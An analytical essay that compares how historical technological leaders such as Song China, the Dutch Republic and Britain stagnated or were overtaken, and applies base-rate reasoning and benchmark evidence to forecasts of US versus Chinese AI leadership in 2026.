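# What theories of historical technological stagnation imply for forecasts of lasting AI leadership

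## What does it mean for a technological leader to stagnate or be overtaken?

A country is the technological leader when its producers use the best techniques achieved anywhere. China, the medieval Islamic world, the Dutch Republic and Britain each led in most fields or in a few important ones, and each lost that lead. Economic historians have argued for decades about why. *How Progress Ends* (Frey, 2025) counts Song China, the Dutch Republic and Victorian Britain among the powers that lost their innovative edge, and draws a warning from them for the United States and China today. Other historians conclude that a rival moved faster, or doubt that these societies declined much.

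Governments, companies and research groups now forecast which country will lead in artificial intelligence, usually the United States or China, and some expect the lead to last. Testing such a forecast against history requires knowing exactly what earlier leaders lost, but the usual terms are imprecise. "Decline" can mean that a society's techniques stopped improving, that its people grew poorer, or that a neighbour did better. In several famous cases, these events happened a century or more apart.

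### Technique, income and first place

In *Long-term Economic growth and the History of Technology*, Mokyr defines a technique as a set of instructions, like a recipe, for producing goods and services. A piano is an object, while playing, tuning and moving it are techniques. So a country leads when its producers know how to get the best results from the best machines, not merely when it owns them. Karel Davids, a historian of Dutch technology, sets a stricter test, under which a leader must play an initiating role in new technologies across a wide variety of fields. A country of superb imitators could lead under the first definition but not under Davids's test.

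A country can also lead in technology without having the highest average income. In the late nineteenth century, American manufacturing workers produced two to two and a half times as much as workers in western Europe, including Britain. Yet on some estimates, British income per head remained comparable to American income until about 1900. *Changing Economic Leadership* (Frankema, Woltjer and Smits, 2013) gives the usual explanation, which is that in 1907 only about 12% of British workers were still in low-productivity farming, against 33% in the United States, and a larger share of the British population had jobs.

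From here on, stagnation means a marked slowing of a society's own technical progress, whatever others do. Holland, the richest province of the Dutch Republic, is a clear example. In *The character of growth before ‘modern economic growth’*, van Zanden and van Leeuwen (2011) reconstructed the province's national accounts from tolls, taxes and company books. Their estimates of growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, suggest a surge of technological change between 1540 and 1620, followed by two centuries of much smaller improvements.

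A technological leader is overtaken when another society advances faster and takes first place, even if the old leader is still advancing. Between 1899 and 1913, for example, output per worker grew by 0.84% a year in Britain, but Britain lost ground to the United States, where the rate was 1.72% (Crafts 2020, *British Relative Economic Decline in the Aftermath of German Unification*).

If a leader at level L grows at rate g and a follower at level F grows at a faster rate h, the follower catches up after ln(L/F)/(h − g) years. The time depends on the size of the gap and the difference in growth rates, so a leader can be overtaken without slowing down, and one that is barely growing can stay ahead for a long time if the others are barely growing too. German income per head was 56% of the British level in 1871, and from then until 1913 it grew by 1.48% a year, against 0.81% in Britain. At those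 rates, Germany would have needed a little under 90 years to catch up. This is only an illustration, because income is a rough measure of technology and followers tend to slow down as the gap closes.

Before about 1800, stagnation was normal. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), written for the economics prize that Mokyr shared that year, shows that income per head in England and Sweden barely rose between 1300 and 1700, despite windmills and the printing press. In the past two centuries, both countries have grown by around 1.5% a year. Mokyr argues that earlier craftsmen mostly knew that a method worked but not why, which made it hard to build on.

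Goldstone (2021), in *Dating the Great Divergence*, calls the exceptions "efflorescences", bursts of new technique, trade and income that lasted a few decades, after which a society usually kept most of its gains but stopped adding to them. His examples include Song China, the caliphate of Baghdad and Golden Age Holland. A pre-industrial leader's slowdown therefore needs less explanation than the burst that came before it. Of the four leaders discussed here, only Britain after 1870 lost its place when steady growth had become normal, which makes its case the closest to the present.

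The invention of a technology is also distinct from its diffusion, meaning its later spread among users, firms and countries. Paper is a Chinese invention. Mokyr lists it with navigational instruments, Arabic numerals and the lateen sail among the things medieval Europe took from other societies, and European printers later used it in enormous quantities. The country where a technology begins may gain less from it than the country where it spreads furthest.

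### Four leaders that lost their place

Under the Song dynasty (960–1279), China had printing, gunpowder, the magnetic compass and a large iron industry at a time when western Europe had little to match them. Macfarlane and Cullen, in *China and industrialization*, judge that China was far ahead of the West in technology and science by 1400. China was also rich. Broadberry, Guan and Li (2021), in *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, estimate that income per head fell from about $1,000 under the Northern Song to about $600 by the middle of the Qing dynasty (1644–1912), in 1990 dollars adjusted for purchasing power.

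It is harder to say when China lost its lead. In an earlier study, Broadberry and colleagues found that China as a whole had fallen behind Italy by 1300. But China was the size of a continent, so a fairer comparison is between its richest region and Europe's richest country. On that comparison, China stayed close until about 1700. The economist Peter Solar interprets similar data as showing that a gap opened in the fifteenth or sixteenth century, while Goldstone dates the decisive break as late as 1800. The estimates rely on the strong assumption that the richest Chinese region was always 75% above the national average, a ratio measured only in the nineteenth century.

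China both stagnated and was overtaken, though its fall in income per person overstates the stagnation. Between 1700 and 1840, total output rose by about three quarters in the revised series of Broadberry and colleagues, while population tripled and farmland per person shrank. A country can grow poorer this way without its techniques getting worse. China did not develop enough new techniques to outpace population growth, whereas Britain did after 1800.

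This history is the background to the Needham question, named after Joseph Needham (1900–1995), the British biochemist who became the leading Western historian of Chinese science. Sivin (1982), in *Why the Scientific Revolution Did Not Take Place in China*, quotes the classic version. Needham asked why modern science, with its mathematical hypotheses about nature and their implications for advanced technology, arose only in the West, in Galileo's time, and "why modern science had not developed in Chinese civilization". He also asked why China had been better than Europe at putting knowledge of nature to practical use for some fifteen centuries before that. Economists have since adapted the puzzle. Lin (1995), in *The Needham Puzzle*, asks why the Industrial Revolution did not originate in China. This is a different question, because a country might have modern science without factories, or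 build factories using science developed elsewhere.

Sivin, a historian of Chinese science, thinks the question is a bad one. He argues that historical research cannot establish why something did not happen, and that by the usual criteria of historians of science, eighteenth-century China did have a scientific revolution, though without the social consequences people expect of one. This is a good objection to any theory that treats Europe's path as the natural course and looks for whatever blocked it elsewhere. It is a weaker objection to asking when, and in which industries, producers in one region fell behind those in another, because evidence can support or undermine the answer.

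The Islamic world's lead was mainly scientific. Scholars of various religions working under Muslim rule translated Greek works into Arabic from the eighth century and later made advances in algebra and trigonometry that were useful to the officials who paid for them. The sociologist Toby Huff judged this science probably the most advanced in the world until the end of the fourteenth century. The traditional account dates the decline to around 1100. *Religion and the Rise and Fall of Islamic Science* (Chaney, 2023) tested that account using records of more than 42,000 historical authors. The share who had worked on scientific subjects fell from 4.0% among those who died in the tenth century to 1.4% among those who died in the fifteenth.

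Chaney's figures support a decline more clearly than they support 1100 as the turning point. The share fell to 3.0% in the eleventh century, was still 3.0% in the thirteenth, and then halved over the next two hundred years. A falling share could reflect an increase in religious writers, but the number of scientists in the sample also falls, from roughly 210 to roughly 40. That drop is hard to interpret because the mix of sources changes, with authors from Muslim Spain making up a fifth of the tenth-century sample and almost none of the fifteenth-century one. However, Chaney gets the same pattern from medieval Islamic sources alone. The historians George Saliba and Sonja Brentjes reject the story of decline and point to important scientific work after the supposed turning point, but such work could have continued even if there was much less science overall. On this evidence, the Islamic world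 stagnated first and Europe passed it afterwards, at least in science. Little can be inferred from it about workshops, ships or farms.

The Dutch Republic led in industrial technique. In the Zaan district, near Amsterdam, hundreds of windmills powered industries such as sawing timber, pressing oil and making paper. In a review of Davids's history, reproduced in Klein's *Dutch Treat* (2009), William TeBrake stresses how badly the technological and economic timelines match. The technological lead began to peak only in the late seventeenth century, when the Dutch economy was already in decline, and England took it over only after 1780. Goldstone's reading of the national accounts suggests an even greater mismatch, since Holland's total output quadrupled between 1540 and 1640 but was not much more than a tenth above its 1640 level in any decade up to 1807.

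So the richest Dutch province had stopped growing for well over a century before the country lost its technical lead. Both findings can be true, because Dutch mills and shipyards could remain the best in Europe without improving much until foreigners reached their standard. Geography may also explain some of the gap, since Davids writes about the whole northern Netherlands while the accounts cover a single province, and the poorer provinces did better after 1650. Van Zanden and van Leeuwen do not accept Goldstone's long stagnation and infer almost continuous, if very unstable, growth in income per head from the same accounts, but they agree that the great technical surge was over early in the seventeenth century. The Dutch slowed before they lost the lead, and Frankema and colleagues likewise date Britain's takeover in income per head to the late eighteenth century.

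In 1870 Britain, the first industrial nation, led in cotton textiles, coal, iron, steam power and shipping. Crafts estimates that trend growth in British output per hour worked fell from 2.15% a year in 1869 to 0.84% in 1890, just as electricity, synthetic chemicals and mass-produced steel were opening new industries. By 1913 the United States had passed Britain in income per head, and Frankema and colleagues argue that the American challenge was serious long before 1900. Germany's share of world manufacturing output rose from 4.9% in 1880 to 14.8% in 1913, while Britain's fell from 22.9% to 13.6%.

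By 1901 German industry had higher labour productivity than British industry, and German producers were clearly ahead in chemicals, cement, and iron and steel. Britain kept its advantage in several other manufactures and in services, and remained the richer country. Historians have long disagreed about whether Britain failed. In 1970 the economic historian McCloskey argued that the British economy was growing as fast as its resources and the available technology allowed. Crafts accepts much of that argument but finds weaknesses in scientific training and research, and concludes that there was "no massive growth failure". Of the four cases, Britain's is the closest to simple overtaking, though its economy did slow after 1870, which let its rivals overtake it faster.

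### Six families of explanation

Historians have offered many reasons for these losses, and most of them fall into six groups.

- Threatened interests and institutions: people whose income or authority rests on an old way of doing things use laws, guilds, schools or courts to hold back the new one, as Chaney thinks religious leaders did with science in the Islamic world.
- Political centralization: a single ruler can shut down a line of work across a whole civilization, whereas an inventor turned away by one of several competing states can try the next.
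- Factor prices, meaning the costs of labour, energy, land and capital: where wages are high and fuel is cheap, labour-saving machines pay for themselves sooner, so firms there develop them first.
- Change of technology: when a new kind of technique replaces an old one, the skills, equipment and habits that made a country the leader lose much of their value.
- Knowledge networks: techniques travel with migrants, books, machines and students, and a lead shrinks when outsiders learn quickly or when the leader cuts itself off from what others know.
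- Breadth of use: first place goes in the end to the country that puts a technology to work across most of its economy, wherever the invention was made.

Some of these are mainly theories of stagnation. In these, entrenched interests or central control would slow a society even if it had no rivals. The theories based on factor prices, a change of technology and breadth of use are mostly theories of overtaking, in which a rival gains an advantage without any mistake by the leader. Theories based on knowledge networks can be either. An observer who watches only whether the leading country is still making progress will notice stagnation but may entirely miss that a rival is overtaking it.

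### The same questions asked of AI

An AI model here means a program whose behaviour comes from training on very large amounts of data. Training sets the values of billions of internal numbers called parameters or weights. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Compute means the chips and computing time used to train and run models. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, so a country with fewer chips can make up some of the difference with better methods.

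An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A foreign firm that bought a Dutch windmill still needed a miller, but a firm that downloads an open-weight model gets a working copy of the finished product at once. It does not get the data, methods or chips used to make the model, so it cannot necessarily build the next one. Capability can also spread from leader to follower through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Distillation can work even when the leader keeps its weights secret, because customers have to see the model's answers. Export controls are government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad, here mainly American limits on sales to China, and are meant to keep a rival short of compute.

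Analysts usually measure a national lead by how many months a follower takes to match a capability the leader has already reached. A lead that stays constant in months gives the leader a larger advantage in what it can do when progress speeds up, and a smaller one when progress slows. If a measure of capability doubles every year, a follower six months behind has about 70% of the leader's capability. If it doubles every two months, a follower six months behind has one eighth.

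A forecast that a country's AI leadership will last therefore needs to specify the kind of leadership, the rival, and the unit of comparison. Leadership could mean having the best model, making the best chips, owning the most compute, or using AI most widely in ordinary businesses. Different countries can lead in each, much as the best factories and the highest average income were in different countries in the 1890s. The rival matters too. Someone in London in 1871 who predicted that Britain would still be ahead in 1913 would have been right about Germany in income per head, wrong about Germany in steel and chemicals, and wrong about the United States on most measures. The unit matters because how China compared with Holland in 1600 depends on whether we count the whole empire or only its richest region. Similarly, a forecast about AI could compare countries' best laboratories or their whole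 industries.

A forecast of lasting AI leadership has to say how large the lead is and how it is measured, because a lead of a few months on a published test and a lead large enough to give military or economic control over others are claims of very different strength, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other. It also has to say how long the lead would last. "Lasting" could mean until 2030, until a particular capability arrives, or permanently, and a claim of permanent leadership conflicts with what historians call Cardwell's law, the observation that no society has stayed technologically creative for long. The forecast should also define losing the lead, including whether it is enough for a rival's model to rank first for three months or whether the rival has to stay ahead for a year across most of the tasks that people pay for.

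## How long have technological leads lasted, and how well were they forecast?

Donald Cardwell, a British historian of science and technology, held that no country stays "very creative" for more than a short stretch of history, as quoted in an essay on the economics website Econlib. Mokyr named this Cardwell's law and proposed a mechanism for it. In *Creative Forces*, a 1993 essay in the magazine Reason, he argued that any society left on its own will be technologically creative only briefly, because people who distrust novelty or stand to lose from it eventually slow it down through laws and institutions. He compared history to a relay race in which each society carries the torch for a short time and hands it on, so world technology keeps advancing as long as some independent state is ready to take over.

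The condition "left on its own" weakens the law considerably for AI. Mokyr thought that rival states keep one another creative, because a ruler who suppresses an idea risks a neighbour adopting it and the inventor emigrating. The law should therefore hold best in an isolated empire and worst in a country in a close race with another, which is the situation in most forecasts of AI leadership.

Cardwell's Law is also about creativity, and a country can stop being creative long before it loses its lead. Holland's surge of technical change was over by 1620, but the Dutch lead lasted at least another 160 years, or about 240 counting from the start of the surge. Even if Cardwell was right about how long societies stay inventive, a forecaster who reads his law as a limit on leadership will expect leads to end sooner than they do.

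### How good is the evidence for Cardwell's law?

The law is hard to refute because it gives no number of years. "Historically short" could mean a few decades or a few centuries. Mokyr (1992), in *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, called technological creativity "rare and ephemeral" even in market economies. Mokyr partly blamed resistance to new methods for Britain's decline from workshop of the world to follower within two generations, but conceded that the effects of this resistance "do not lend themselves readily to measurement and testing".

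Historians usually cite only a few cases of technological leadership, and they chose them with hindsight. China, the Islamic world, the Dutch Republic and Britain are on the list partly because they lost their lead. The United States took over from Britain between about 1890 and 1913, and its lead over the older industrial countries has lasted between 113 and 136 years so far. Britain's lasted about as long, from the 1780s to the same handover. The American lead is what statisticians call "censored", meaning that it is still running, and leaving it out makes leads look shorter than they are.

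Historians also disagree about when China fell behind Europe, with dates ranging from about 1300 to 1800. If we count from the founding of the Song dynasty in 960, China's lead lasted roughly 340 to 840 years.

Counting inventions from every country can reduce the problem of hindsight. In *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026) used language models to identify 54,079 technological innovations up to 1999 in the English Wikipedia and record the year and country of each. Over the past three centuries, one or two countries at a time produced half of the world's innovations. Britain was the largest source from the Industrial Revolution through the nineteenth century, and the United States had overtaken it by the early twentieth.

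Their figures for innovations per head support the law for Britain and contradict it for the United States. British inventiveness was extraordinarily high during and after the first Industrial Revolution and has stagnated since. American inventiveness rose steadily for more than two centuries. The law could still hold if two centuries counts as a short time, but it would then imply almost nothing about the next ten or twenty years. The British case is also hard to explain with Mokyr's mechanism, because Buera and colleagues see no obvious deterioration in British institutions during the stagnation. Mokyr could reply that the resistance worked through schools and trade unions, where broad measures of institutional quality would miss it.

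Wikipedia is an odd source for this, since its English-language editors might favour English-speaking inventors. A comparison with patents for 1970 to 1999 found no systematic tilt towards English-speaking countries, although the American count per patent was higher than the British, French or German one. Nobody can run that check for 1800. The country figures also add up innovations over the previous 50 years, so they would be slow to show a recent American decline.

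Creative cities fit Cardwell's description better than countries do. Records of about 22,000 notable artists, scholars and business people in Europe between the eleventh and nineteenth centuries show that the most creative cities kept their advantage for a while and then lost it. The top of the creativity ranking changed more than the population ranking, while small and uncreative cities mostly stayed that way. According to the Econlib essay, Manchester and Houston each spent a few decades at the forefront, Manchester in the Industrial Revolution and Houston in space exploration, and Tokyo went from a world capital of technology in the 1980s to long economic stagnation.

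The same essay says that the San Francisco Bay Area has lost its leading position. That judgment was premature, since OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build frontier models, are both based in San Francisco. In any case, a country can keep its lead after one of its cities declines. American leadership continued after Houston's best decades because other American cities took over. How long one city leads is therefore a poor guide to how long a country does.

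### Old advantages persist, but not first place

There is also evidence that technological advantages last for centuries. Comin, Easterly and Gong (2010) scored the territories of more than 100 modern countries on whether people there used particular technologies in 1000 BC, in the year 0 and in 1500, before European colonization. The 24 items for 1500 include firearms, paper, the magnetic compass, steel, ocean-going ships and the main form of farming. The 1500 score explains 18% of the variation in log income per head between countries in 2002.

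Migration explains much of the rest. The United States, Canada and Australia had some of the lowest scores in 1500 but are now among the richest countries, because Europeans settled there and brought their techniques with them. Scoring each country by where its present population's ancestors lived in 1500 raises the share explained to 50%. On average, a population whose ancestors had none of the technologies would have one twenty-sixth of the income of a population whose ancestors had them all.

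This is compatible with Cardwell's law, because the gap that persisted was between the advanced group and everyone else, while the order within the advanced group changed.

| Region | 1000 BC | Year 0 | 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| China | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| India | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Arab world and Iran | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

Western Europe ranked last of the four civilizations in 1000 BC and first in 1500. Comin and colleagues call the question of whether Europe or China was ahead "second-order" compared with the gap between these civilizations and most of the world, and they do not try to explain Chinese and Islamic stagnation. Their scores measure use regardless of where a technology was invented, so Europe gets full credit for gunpowder and paper, which it learned about from elsewhere. They also doubt that their results help much in predicting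 the future.

For AI, this kind of evidence supports a forecast that the United States and China will both stay far ahead of most countries, but it is almost no help in predicting which of the two will be first.

### Faster diffusion has not yet meant shorter leads

New technologies now reach other countries much sooner than they used to, which might shorten leads. Comin and Hobijn, in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated that countries adopted a technology on average 47 years after its invention, and adopted newer ones faster. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries' levels of use converge three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. They also found that the same countries tend to rank high across technologies.

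*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries. The average lag was 117 years for mechanical spindles, invented in 1779, 51 for the telephone, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for fourth-generation mobile networks. But recent inventions that need a lot of equipment can still spread slowly. Solar power took 56 years from the first silicon cell, and electric cars took 37 from a 1973 prototype. The researchers dropped 43% of their estimates as implausible or too imprecise.

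American leadership has already lasted about as long as British leadership did, even though the lags collapsed over the same century, so shorter lags have not meant shorter leads. One reason may be that using a technology is easier than inventing the next one. Buera and colleagues separately estimate the barriers to producers obtaining foreign ideas and to researchers building on them, and find that the barriers for researchers tend to be higher. By their account, Japan and China grew very fast between 1950 and 2000 while inventing little.

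A country can have fourth-generation phones two years after their launch without being able to design the equipment, just as someone can download an open-weight model without being able to develop one. So adoption lags measure how long a leader has a technology to itself, which may be much shorter than how long it stays the leader.

### Two ways to count

A forecaster with no special theory of AI can start by asking how often the leader changed in similar cases. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) reproduces useful figures for this from the economic historian Angus Maddison, which give income per head in 1970 US dollars.

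| Country | 1700 | 1820 | 1870 | 1950 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 440 | 400 | 831 | 1,773 | 4,396 |
| Britain | 288 | 454 | 972 | 2,094 | 3,981 |
| United States | – | 372 | 764 | 3,211 | 6,055 |
| Japan | – | 251 | 251 | 585 | 4,419 |

Income is a rough proxy for technological leadership, as the Dutch and American cases in the previous section showed. One advantage of using it here is that the exact dates hardly affect the number of leadership changes. Whether Britain passed the Netherlands in 1780 or 1810, there were two changes of leader in 279 years.

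Two changes in 279 years is a rate of about 0.7% a year. If that rate is constant, the chance that a lead survives t years is e^(−0.0072t), or 93% for ten years, 84% for 25 and 70% for 50. Extending the count to 2026, with the United States still ahead of the other three, raises the ten-year figure only to 94%.

This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only two events. A standard 95% interval for the yearly risk of losing the lead runs from about 0.1% to 2.6%, so the chance of keeping it for ten years could be anywhere from 77% to 99%. The calculation also ignores the size of the lead. The Dutch were 53% ahead of Britain in 1700 and behind it in 1820, while Britain was only 27% ahead of the United States in 1870.

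The alternative is to count technological upheavals instead of years. Historians usually distinguish three industrial revolutions: the first with steam and textile machinery, the second with electricity, chemicals and the combustion engine, and the third with the transistor and the computer. Leadership changed in two of the three, passing from the Dutch to the British around the first and from the British to the Americans around the second. The United States kept it through the third.

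With so few cases, it would be overconfident to use the raw frequency of 67% as the estimate. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary case of each outcome, which gives (2 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 60%. This estimate is still very uncertain, because its 95% range runs from 19% to 93% and the count depends on historians dividing the past into three revolutions rather than, say, five.

A 60% chance of losing the lead during a revolution cannot be compared directly with a 93% chance of keeping it for ten years without assuming how long the revolution lasts. If it lasts 40 years, roughly the time from 1870 to 1913 in which Britain fell behind, and the risk is the same each year, the leader has an 80% chance of keeping its lead for the first ten. If AI compresses the revolution into ten years, the chance is 40%. The same historical record can therefore give a forecast of 93%, 80% or 40%, depending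 only on assumptions about what kind of technology AI is and how fast it develops.

Counting by revolutions makes sense if AI is a fourth revolution that makes the old leader's experience less useful. Brezis and colleagues model how this can happen when firms in the leading country see no reason to give up methods they are good at for new ones that start out worse. But AI could just as well be a later stage of the computer revolution, in which case the leader has already come through the riskiest period and the yearly rate is the better guide. Buera and colleagues offer some support for the yearly rate. They find that countries gain and lose the lead in invention across most fields at once, and that specializing in a field that later becomes important does not explain these shifts. A new field would then threaten the leader less than counting by revolutions implies.

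On this evidence, the 40% figure depends on two strong assumptions, a real break with earlier computing and a transition completed within ten years. Forecasters who expect both should abandon the 93% figure, while those who doubt either can reasonably start between 80% and 93% for general American technological leadership over the next decade. Neither way of counting applies to the narrower question of which country has the best AI model, because a follower a few months behind could take first place with a single release.

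### Earlier forecasts that a leader would fall

In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and many Americans feared that their country was losing the technological competition. The Reason essay credits that fear with stimulating American research and development "like nothing else". The Soviet Union led in an important field for a few years, but it never came close to the United States in most industries, and it broke up in 1991. In 1992 Mokyr counted it with Song China among the economies whose rulers could control the choice of technique, and argued that resistance to change tends to be stronger in such systems. The argument is plausible, but it was easier to make in 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up, than in 1957.

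Warnings like this are hard to judge as forecasts, because they can prevent the predicted outcome. If Americans spent more on science because they expected to lose, their success does not show that the fear was foolish. But they may have exaggerated the threat, since they took one spectacular achievement as a sign of general strength.

By the early 1990s, Japan was the expected successor to the United States. Mokyr reported a widespread feeling that the United States was "on the verge of succumbing to Cardwell's Law" as it lost ground in industries such as cars and consumer electronics, and compared the mood of the American business press with that of the British press around 1900. Brezis and colleagues listed the periods of Dutch, British and American leadership, then added that "we may be seeing the United States overtaken by Japan". They cited the income figures above, in which the United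 States was still 37% ahead of Japan in 1979.

The paper's figures show Japanese income per head growing by about 7.2% a year between 1950 and 1979, and American income by 2.2%. At those rates the gap would have closed in less than seven years, around 1986. That extrapolation had already failed when the paper appeared in 1993, and in comparable prices Japanese income per head never reached the American level. Japan grew so fast because it was catching up. Buera and colleagues find that its income per head rose about elevenfold between 1950 and 2000 with only modest innovation of its own. Growth of that kind slows as the follower runs out of technology to adopt.

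The people who worried about Japan were partly right, since Japanese firms did take over much of the consumer electronics business and a large part of the car market. Their mistake was to infer general leadership from these industries. One explanation for why it did not follow is that Japan made excellent electronics but used computers less widely across its economy. A forecast that China will lead in AI because it leads in some AI products, or is closing the gap quickly, could go wrong in the same way.

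The British pessimists of 1900 were right, though they were describing a change already under way as much as forecasting one. A forecast based only on the yearly rate of past changes in leadership would have done worse. The lead changed once between 1700 and 1870, which implies a 78% chance that Britain would still be first in 1913. The same method does better than the alarms of 1957 and 1993, because both times it predicts that American leadership was very likely to last another ten years, which it did.

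All of these were predictions that a leader would fall. Such predictions get published and remembered, while people who expect a lead to continue seldom write down a dated forecast. Two of the three predictions failed, which is a reason to discount the next one, but it isn't evidence of how reliable confident forecasts of lasting leadership are. Such a forecast would have looked safe in 1870 but been wrong within 43 years.

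## Who leads in AI at the end of 2026, and by how much?

The United States has the most capable AI models at the end of 2026. Chinese companies make the next best, and most careful estimates put them four to eight months behind. Other 2026 estimates are as short as a couple of weeks, and after one Chinese release in July a few analysts concluded that China had caught up. The estimates disagree mostly because they measure different things.

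### Months behind on general ability

Epoch AI, a research group, combines models' results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In a comparison that predates the models of 2026, every model that took first place on the index from 2023 onward came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

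The index relies on item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a simple version. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)). Researchers find the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, which lets them compare models evaluated on different tests.

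In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) found that it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. On CAISI's scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time.

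The gap between DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 varied a lot by subject. On three sets of school math competition problems, DeepSeek V4 scored 96% or 97% and was never more than three points behind GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

DeepSeek's own published results made V4 look about as capable as American models that were two months old. CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in an American lead, but it chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's score on one public test. CAISI's eight months is therefore the better estimate of the overall gap, though DeepSeek's two months may be accurate for the kinds of task DeepSeek chose.

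The next Chinese model, GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June, did somewhat better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it matched GPT-5.2 of December 2025 overall, a lag of six months. In hacking it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 of February, a lag of four months. Z.ai had placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found that it scored well below Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

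### Kimi K3 and the claim that China had caught up

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The blogger scaling01 (2026) counted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that, of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three American models were less than two months old. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

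A week after K3's launch, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of the model's hacking ability. One part asked models to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, above GLM-5.2's 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker wants, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

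The other part was a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, and the best American models got to step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, and the best American models in six or seven.

In a preliminary test of hacking ability, UK AISI and CAISI called K3 "significantly below" the best models but did not estimate the gap in months. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, interpreted the result as a lag of about six months, and in the Council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) he put China six to eight months behind overall. A preliminary test of one skill is weak support for these estimates. It does show that K3 still trailed in hacking, which none of Moonshot's benchmarks covered.

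K3 was much closer in other areas. According to scaling01, it was comparable to the American frontier in coding and tied with Fable 5 for best at writing efficient low-level code for AI chips. But on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. scaling01 estimated K3's Epoch score from early results and arrived at a general lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The same method gave a lag of about a month and a half on a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

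### Why the measurements disagree

The measured American lead in AI depends heavily on the choice of tests, as a change to the Artificial Analysis index in October 2026 showed. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, which scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Franzen 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). As of 26 October, it ranked fourth in the world, three points behind the best American model (박 2026, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*). The next day Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of the index, on which the gap between the best American and the best Chinese model was 12 points.

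According to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), tests with unpublished questions or answers make up 60% of the new version's score, up from 45%, and four long, complicated tasks that a model has to carry out by itself make up 55%. In a test of independent research, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%.

Unpublished tests matter because a company can train its models, on purpose or by accident, on questions that anyone can look up. But that can't be the whole explanation, because one of CAISI's hacking benchmarks is public, and DeepSeek V4 scored 32% on it against 71% for GPT-5.5. Hard tasks also separate models better than easy ones such as school mathematics, where every good model scores above 95%. Artificial Analysis made both changes at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the jump from three points to twelve.

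Percentage leads in preference scores mean very little, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. On Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model had 1,503 points in March 2026 and the best Chinese model had 1,464. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* expressed this as a lead of 2.7% and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the lead to 1.6% without changing any votes.

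Under the standard chess formula, which Arena's ratings resemble, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That is a small advantage in how much people like the answers, but the model could still have a large advantage on tasks that most voters never set. Stanford HAI also reported other researchers' criticism that companies can test several variants on Arena and adapt models to its users, so that a high rank partly reflects this tuning.

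Bloomberg Intelligence's figures need similar care. Its analysts put the US-China performance gap at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and at about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). A large part of the June improvement came from GLM-5.2, the same model that CAISI found to be six months behind. Both figures could be right, since one measures a difference in performance and the other a lag in time.

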